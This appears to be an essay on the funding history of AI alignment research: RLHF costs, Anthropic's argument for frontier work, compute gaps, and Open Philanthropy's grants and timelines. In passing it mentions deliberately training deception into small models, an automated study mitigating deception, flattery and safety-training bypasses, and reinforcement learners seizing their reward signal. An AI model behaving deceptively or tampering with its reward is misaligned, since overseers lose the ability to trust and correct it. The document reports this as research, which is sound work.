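Costs rose quickly once researchers applied RLHF to language. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (days of running one graphics card) for the reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model, while one Atari run had taken a single GPU-day on an older card. Contractors also spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Even OpenAI's team could not afford to collect an equivalent number of high-quality human-written summaries, which would have made the comparison with ordinary training fairer.

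A philanthropist could still have afforded these costs. If a graphics card rented for $2 an hour, 320 GPU-days would cost about $15,000. At $15 an hour, each thousand hours of contractors' time would cost another $15,000. Ought had received a $1 million grant the previous November.

OpenAI's main advantage was that the team did not have to pay for its starting models or engineering support. Colleagues had already trained the language models that the team started from. The paper thanks them, along with many people who maintained OpenAI's computing infrastructure and an engineer who wrote fast code for its graphics cards. A nonprofit would have had to hire such people for a project that might need them for only a few months.

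Larger models also improved the results. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8%. A lab with access to larger models could therefore get better results without collecting more human judgements.

Much of the computing behind InstructGPT went into training the original model. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.

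| Training run | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, original training | 3,640 |
| InstructGPT, imitating contractors' responses | 4.9 |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | 60 |

The two InstructGPT training runs together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. A graphics card performing 100 trillion operations a second would need 600 days for the reinforcement learning and 100 years to train GPT-3. These figures leave out experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues said that the whole project, including those runs and the human data, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

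Alignment research on GPT-3 was fairly cheap for anyone who had the model's weights. OpenAI sold access through an API but did not release the weights, so outsiders could test the model but could not train it with the RLHF process OpenAI used. To repeat the experiment independently at full size, a funder would first have had to pay to train a new model.

InstructGPT also depended on customers' prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its API users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so they were disproportionately people in the company's networks. An outside group could have hired 40 contractors as OpenAI did, some of them through the freelancing site Upwork, but it would have had much more trouble collecting thousands of genuine requests to a model it did not sell. Ouyang and colleagues saw the use of customers' prompts as a strength, because earlier alignment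 research had relied on theory, small artificial problems or public datasets, and customers showed them which techniques worked in practice.

Smaller experiments were still possible. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. In some of their most striking results, both the summarisation paper and InstructGPT reported that people preferred the outputs of models about that size, trained with human feedback, to those of far larger models trained without it. An outside group with a few hundred thousand dollars could probably have attempted something similar, although it would have needed good engineers and could not have shown that the method worked at 175 billion parameters.

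Experiments of this kind are still expensive for a nonprofit. Redwood's total expenses were 3.3 times what it spent on wages, even though it worked with fairly small models.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic made the fullest argument that safety research belongs inside a company that builds large models. It said in March 2023 that one could imagine a world in which researchers did useful experiments on smaller, less capable models, but that it did not think we live in one. It considered large models different in kind from small ones, partly because some abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. It then gave four more specific reasons:

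- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers may make little progress on those problems without such systems.
- Some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI, work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how methods and models change with size, because they are trying to make future models safe.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need convincing evidence of this, which probably has to come from large models.

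Anthropic believed that buying access to another company's models would not be enough. It said that interpretability, retraining and reinforcement learning all required it to develop its own. It also wanted to learn how to put new safety research into real systems quickly, which would be harder for a separate research institute.

If this argument is right, ordinary grants were poorly suited to a large part of prosaic research. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used for the best models grew about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and roughly another 50-fold by 2023. Even a nonprofit that had raised enough to train its own GPT-3 would have been far behind within three years. Someone who wanted safety researchers to have the latest models would have done better to invest in a lab or persuade one to share its models, and several of the field's main donors did invest in Anthropic.

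The obvious objection is that Anthropic benefits from the conclusion. A company that sells AI has every reason to say that safety requires it to build more powerful AI, and Anthropic published the argument just as it was starting to offer its Claude models to the public. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside the company, says that Anthropic's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", and lists too little computing power and a botched training run among the dangers. On this view, falling behind commercially is itself a safety problem.

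Anthropic's argument for building large models was convenient for the company, but it could still be true, and Anthropic did make some sacrifice for it. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety-minded research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, though critics think it underrates this danger. If large models really do change in sudden and unpredictable ways, that is a reason to study them but also to be slow to build them.

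Not all four reasons require the latest model. Researchers can learn a good deal about how a method changes with model size by comparing several open models (those whose weights anyone can download). A method that needed one of the largest models in 2022 may run on a much smaller one a few years later. The other two reasons are harder to address from outside the companies, because a problem that first appears in the most capable system can't be studied in a weaker one. These two also mattered least in the main period, when no system was close to human ability across most tasks.

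Anthropic's own research is good evidence that small models are useful. Its interpretability researchers had discovered a mechanism in small language models that seems to account for much of how models learn from examples in a prompt. The company also planned to deliberately train harmful tendencies, such as deception, into small models, because doing this to a large one could be dangerous. A small model is the better choice for this kind of work, and an outside group could use one too.

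Christiano's view of the alignment problem suggests a different reason for safety researchers to be near leading systems. He expected competition to push developers towards whatever AI worked best, even if they could not be sure that it shared their aims. A safety method that made a system much less useful would be at a disadvantage, so researchers needed methods that barely reduced performance. They can measure that reduction most convincingly on the systems companies want to sell. In their work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues similarly argued that companies might not adopt a safety technique that made models noticeably worse at other tasks.

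That is an argument for testing finished methods in labs, but good researchers can invent the methods anywhere they have a model just capable enough to try them on.

### The gap between companies and universities

Universities fell behind companies in AI as a whole, not just in alignment. According to MIT Sloan, a paper in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry was taking the lead in basic research that academics had traditionally done. Thompson said that academics were being priced out of deep learning.

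Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In image recognition, companies' models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones by 2021. Some of this might have been because companies and academics had different interests, but academics clearly wanted more computing than they could get. Demand for graphics cards on Canada's national research platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it.

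Much of the difference came from spending. Alphabet spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019 alone, as much as all US non-defence agencies allocated to AI in 2021. The share of new North American AI PhDs who went into industry also rose, from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Researchers may have joined companies for the computers, the salaries or both, so the hiring figures can't show how much computing mattered.

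The average gap in computing power between companies and other groups was smaller in ordinary research than in the largest projects. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that in NeurIPS papers, industry groups used hardware about five times as powerful as that of other groups. Some company teams had no more computing power than academics, but companies carried out most of the very large projects. The paper also points to a shortage of engineering skill, which free graphics cards would not have solved. Running a big cluster takes expertise in distributed computing, which is uncommon in universities because doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams.

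*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports on an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. Most were dissatisfied with the computing their institutions provided, and very few rented more from cloud companies. Some of the better-equipped respondents could use four graphics cards for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer and no cluster. The survey team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so people with strong feelings about computing may be overrepresented.

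*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites what is probably the same survey, in which a typical respondent could use about four cards at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. It also reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from universities. A US government pilot programme to share computing and other AI resources had supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

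Four graphics cards are far too few to train a model like GPT-3, but they would have been plenty for the 2017 RLHF experiment, and they are enough for a lot of current alignment research. Between 70% and 80% of the academics surveyed in 2024 used their cards for tasks such as retraining existing models, running them or training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Interpretability research and tests of safety training rely on these techniques.

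It is less clear that more computing leads to more influential research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. But it cites earlier research on foundation models (large general-purpose models), which found that groups with more graphics cards published more successfully and were cited more. The two results are compatible if computing matters most for research on the largest models. Even there, the link may exist because well-funded groups attract better researchers.

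### What outsiders can do now

Philanthropists now pay for computing directly. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research offered money for API access, cloud computing and human data, with faster decisions on some grants that covered only these expenses. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy encouraged graduate students to apply if they needed more computing for an ambitious project. It limited universities' overhead charges to 10% of a project's direct costs.

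This suggests that by 2025 Open Philanthropy considered lack of computing power a real problem that it could solve. The research areas it listed required very different amounts of computing power. Applicants could investigate whether a model has stable goals by asking it questions through an API. To monitor a model's internal activity, they needed its weights, which ruled out most leading commercial models but left many open ones. Researchers proposing a new, more transparent kind of language model would have to train one from scratch, and Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for them. It set an equally high bar for purely conceptual work on AI risk, though, so it was not just avoiding expensive projects.

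An Anthropic project shows how much alignment research is now possible without a lab's computers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do research on ten known alignment problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. Kirchner worked at Anthropic, Chen was on its fellowship programme, and Wen was at Berkeley.

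For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Every method got about half an hour on one graphics card. A separate program then scored the retrained model on several tests, using the formula

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

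A model that started at 60% and reached 80% would score 0.5 for closing half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores across tests, which falls to zero if a model fails to improve on even one test. The agents could not see the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on an additional test the agents had not known about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed solutions, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, since they could try about 150 methods for each problem while the researchers could not revise theirs. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that existing tests could measure, so the results provide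 little evidence about tasks where nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

An outside group could have afforded almost all of this. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960 per problem, or $9,600 for all ten. Training 150 methods per problem for half an hour each takes 75 hours on one card, which would add $3,000 across the ten problems at an assumed $4 an hour. Scoring the models and running the week-long follow-up experiments on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters would cost extra. The main experiment would still fit comfortably within the smallest grant Open Philanthropy typically offered in 2025. The 30 human ideas may have cost more, up to $36,000, because the researchers paid people $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea.

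The team also published its code, and anyone could download the small models. The agents ran on a closed model, but outsiders could pay to use it through an API.

One experiment was cheap, but outsiders could not have run it, even with a grant, unless Anthropic agreed to share an unfinished copy of a leading commercial model. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 as the automated researcher to retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the retrained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems.

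## Did funders expect advanced AI too late to back prosaic work?

In 2016 and 2017 Open Philanthropy thought that AI that could transform the world was probably more than 20 years away. This helps explain why it was in no great hurry, but not why labs did so much of the prosaic work. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million partly because such AI might arrive sooner, and the head of its technical programme preferred machine-learning research to theory.

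### How long timelines could favour theory

A funder who expects such AI in about 2060 might reason like this:

1. By 2060, developers will probably be using methods that nobody has invented yet.
2. Experiments on today's systems will therefore probably be irrelevant.
3. A theorem about ideal reasoners will still be true in 2060, and a student who starts a doctorate now could be leading a research group long before then.
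4. The money should therefore go to theory and training, and experiments on current systems can wait.

The second step is the weak one, because a method can outlast the systems it was first tried on. Academics published the basic approach behind RLHF in 2012, and OpenAI used it to train a product ten years later. If a method takes ten years to mature, work on it has to start well before it is needed. Training researchers also favours theory less than the third step suggests, since students need problems to work on and most AI researchers had little interest in agent foundations.

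Even a funder who accepts the whole argument may do better to plan for AI arriving early. Suppose current methods have a 50% chance of still mattering if transformative AI arrives within 20 years and a 10% chance if it arrives later, while theory has a 15% chance in both cases. Suppose also that useful research is worth ten times as much in the early case, which is close to Christiano's guess for AI within 15 years. If *q* is the probability of early arrival, the relative values of the two kinds of research are

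prosaic: 10 × 0.5*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

theory: 10 × 0.15*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*).

Prosaic work is worth 0.59 and theory 0.29 when *q* is 10%, but theory is worth slightly more when *q* is 1%, at 0.16 against 0.15. With these invented numbers, a funder should prefer prosaic work whenever the chance of early arrival is above about 1.4%, even if it thinks the most likely date is 2060 or 2100.

### What Karnofsky expected in 2016

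Karnofsky had once put significant weight on the argument that AI would change too much for present-day technical work to matter. By 2016 he had changed his mind, partly because he now saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which he thought made the argument much weaker. He had also talked to researchers about open technical problems and decided that plenty of work was worth doing immediately, however far off transformative AI was.

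Most of his examples were prosaic, such as designing a reinforcement-learning system that won't seize control of its own reward signal. He thought it would be hard to build a community of researchers without concrete problems like these. Yet he thought transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away."

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated a probability of "at least 10%" that transformative AI would be developed within 20 years. He defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do most of the world's 2016 jobs at a similar cost to human workers would count. He called the 10% estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He estimated no more than a 5% chance that meat grown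 from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat by the same date.

He based this partly on a survey of leading AI researchers. Their median answer implied a 10% chance by 2024 of AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and their mean answer implied the same chance by 2034. But he suspected most of them had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who advised him on technical questions: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other researchers, they listed the main unsolved problems in AI. None clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined guesses came to 10% or more.

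Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt also wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others, and it came out the following month. Karnofsky was therefore getting his forecast from people who were helping to set the prosaic agenda. This makes it hard to tell how much his timelines influenced Open Philanthropy's grants and how much his advisers' research preferences did.

Karnofsky considered a 20-year window urgent for a philanthropist, because fields and institutions grow slowly. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI in that time was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but with lower priority. His timelines therefore affected how much attention he gave AI, but he didn't use them to choose between theory and experiments.

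### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed forecast in 2020. She used estimates of the human brain's computing power to work out how much computation it might take to train a transformative model. She then estimated when somebody could afford to train one, allowing for cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

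In *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and he expects her report to affect millions of dollars in funding. Her median was about 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | Transformative AI within 20 years | At least 10% |
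| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI, as software that could speed up economic growth tenfold | 10% by 2031, about 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a somewhat lower bar | About 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050 |

Some of the ten-year change between Cotra's two sets of figures came from a less demanding definition of the event she was forecasting. In 2020 she pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, since such a model could quickly build better ones.

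Her 2020 forecast also expected algorithms to improve too slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on hardware prices and developers' willingness to spend, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by less than four, while 200% multiplies it by 243.

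It is unclear how much the report guided grants. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and said that the draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Karnofsky nevertheless endorsed her method in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, calling it the best available way to make a best guess.

### The grants made under these forecasts

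Open Philanthropy justified its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 partly by the possibility that transformative AI would come "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". It wrote that reducing AI risk would be "disproportionately important" in that case, and it thought OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

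"Sooner than expected" implies that Open Philanthropy expected advanced AI to arrive later, so its largest AI grant up to that time was a bet on something it considered fairly unlikely, as in the calculation above. A funder who had concluded that work near current systems could wait would have had little reason to make that grant.

Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away, so it put building a field ahead of any particular line of research. This helps explain why so much of its early money was general support. But this reasoning doesn't favor theory over prosaic work, because agent foundations is also a particular line of research.

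Dewey, who ran the technical programme, accepted part of the argument from timelines. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he considered agent foundations especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble existing machine learning. Much of his hope for agent foundations depended on advanced AI looking very different from current systems. But he preferred training systems to reason from human examples and feedback, and he expected that approach to fit early advanced AI systems whatever form they took.

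Grants for training fit long timelines much better. Open Philanthropy's five-year fellowships for doctoral students and its support for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley would have made little sense to someone who expected transformative AI in 2020. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large amounts of money in the field. He attributed this to the work of finding and investigating grants, but a funder who expected transformative AI within ten years might have accepted a less careful search. Long timelines may therefore have delayed prosaic work outside the labs even if they didn't lead funders to think it was the wrong kind of work.

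By 2021 Open Philanthropy was asking for research on deep-learning systems, though it still gave no more precise date for the danger than this century. In the request for proposals, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal cited Cotra's 2020 report to support their view that AI could plausibly do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people "later this century". Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for applicants to retrain OpenAI's larger models through its API, so it evidently didn't think experiments on the models of 2021 would be useless by 2050.

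Beckstead and Bergal limited the request to scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. They didn't need to know when this would happen, because if current methods are enough to produce transformative AI, work on them can be useful whether that happens in 10 years or 50. Christiano had made the same point about prosaic alignment in 2016.

### Did long timelines control the money?

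MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks they did. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he accused Open Philanthropy of basing its funding before ChatGPT on two bad estimates: a median of at least 30 years until advanced AI, and a chance of 10% or less that it would ruin the world. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly these views. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and more pessimistic views had controlled substantial amounts of money.

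Even if Yudkowsky is right, his complaint doesn't support the argument that long timelines led funders to favor theory. He thinks Open Philanthropy's timelines made it harder for MIRI, the main group working on agent foundations, to get money. If the argument were right, they should have made it easier. The low estimates of risk could have reduced grants for every kind of alignment research, so they don't explain a preference between theoretical and prosaic work either.

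Some replies disputed his account of who had influence. One commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's staff had median timelines under 30 years, that worldviews with timelines that short strongly affected its decisions, and that staff thought they could do more good if AI came early. The commenter's impression was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at that scenario. People may remember their old forecasts as shorter than they were, but the 2017 explanation of the OpenAI grant supports this account and can't have been influenced by hindsight.

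Public timelines may also have been longer than private ones. Another commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously, but asked for secrecy because they feared that saying so publicly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the risk. This is one anonymous recollection of a private event, so it is weak evidence.

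Open Philanthropy's timelines were long by Yudkowsky's standards, but not by those of most people outside the field. According to the same discussion, Cotra predicted in a 2020 report that somebody would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million.

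### Did the labs expect AI sooner?

If timelines explain why the work was done in labs, lab researchers should have expected advanced AI clearly earlier than funders did. The gap can't have been large in 2016, because Karnofsky's 10% estimate came partly from Amodei and Olah, who both worked at Google Brain around that time.

In 2017, some lab researchers may have started to expect advanced AI sooner than funders did. In the EA Forum version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalled that a couple of leading machine-learning researchers who worked on safety began to argue that year for timelines of about five years, while close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Another forum commenter later remembered interviews in which people at OpenAI and DeepMind gave dates in roughly the second half of the 2020s, but didn't cite the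 interviews. These recollections aren't detailed enough to compare whole organisations.

Expecting AI soon did not reliably lead people to prosaic work. In 2017, eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each graphed when they expected AGI, and their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight medians were within 20 years, but the institute did not mainly do prosaic research. The same year, Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Few people had shorter timelines, yet his Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the main centre of agent foundations research.

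People with longer timelines also do prosaic research. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance. Yet Redwood has run prosaic experiments since it began. People's views on which methods will lead to advanced AI, and whether those methods can be made safe, seem to predict their choice of research better than their timelines do.

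### Did grants rise when the forecasts shortened?

Open Philanthropy put out its big open call for prosaic research in October 2021, before Cotra published her shorter timelines in August 2022. Her views had been changing gradually over two years, so colleagues may have heard about them earlier. Someone who worked on Tom Davidson's later model of AI progress, also for Open Philanthropy, said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, two months after the call.

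Cotra took charge of technical grantmaking within months of publishing her revised timelines. If long timelines had been holding back prosaic grants, those grants should have risen sharply then. Instead, she held off on new open calls because she had too few staff to handle the applications.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants later grew, from $46 million in 2023 to $63.6 million in 2024, though these totals include policy work as well as prosaic research. In 2023 it also gave prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. Yudkowsky says all the money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. A reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* worried that the funder seemed to be treating the problem as less urgent. Its grants still rose the next year, and in 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research. By then ChatGPT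 had made the subject famous and Open Philanthropy had hired more grantmakers, so shorter timelines were only part of the reason for the increase.
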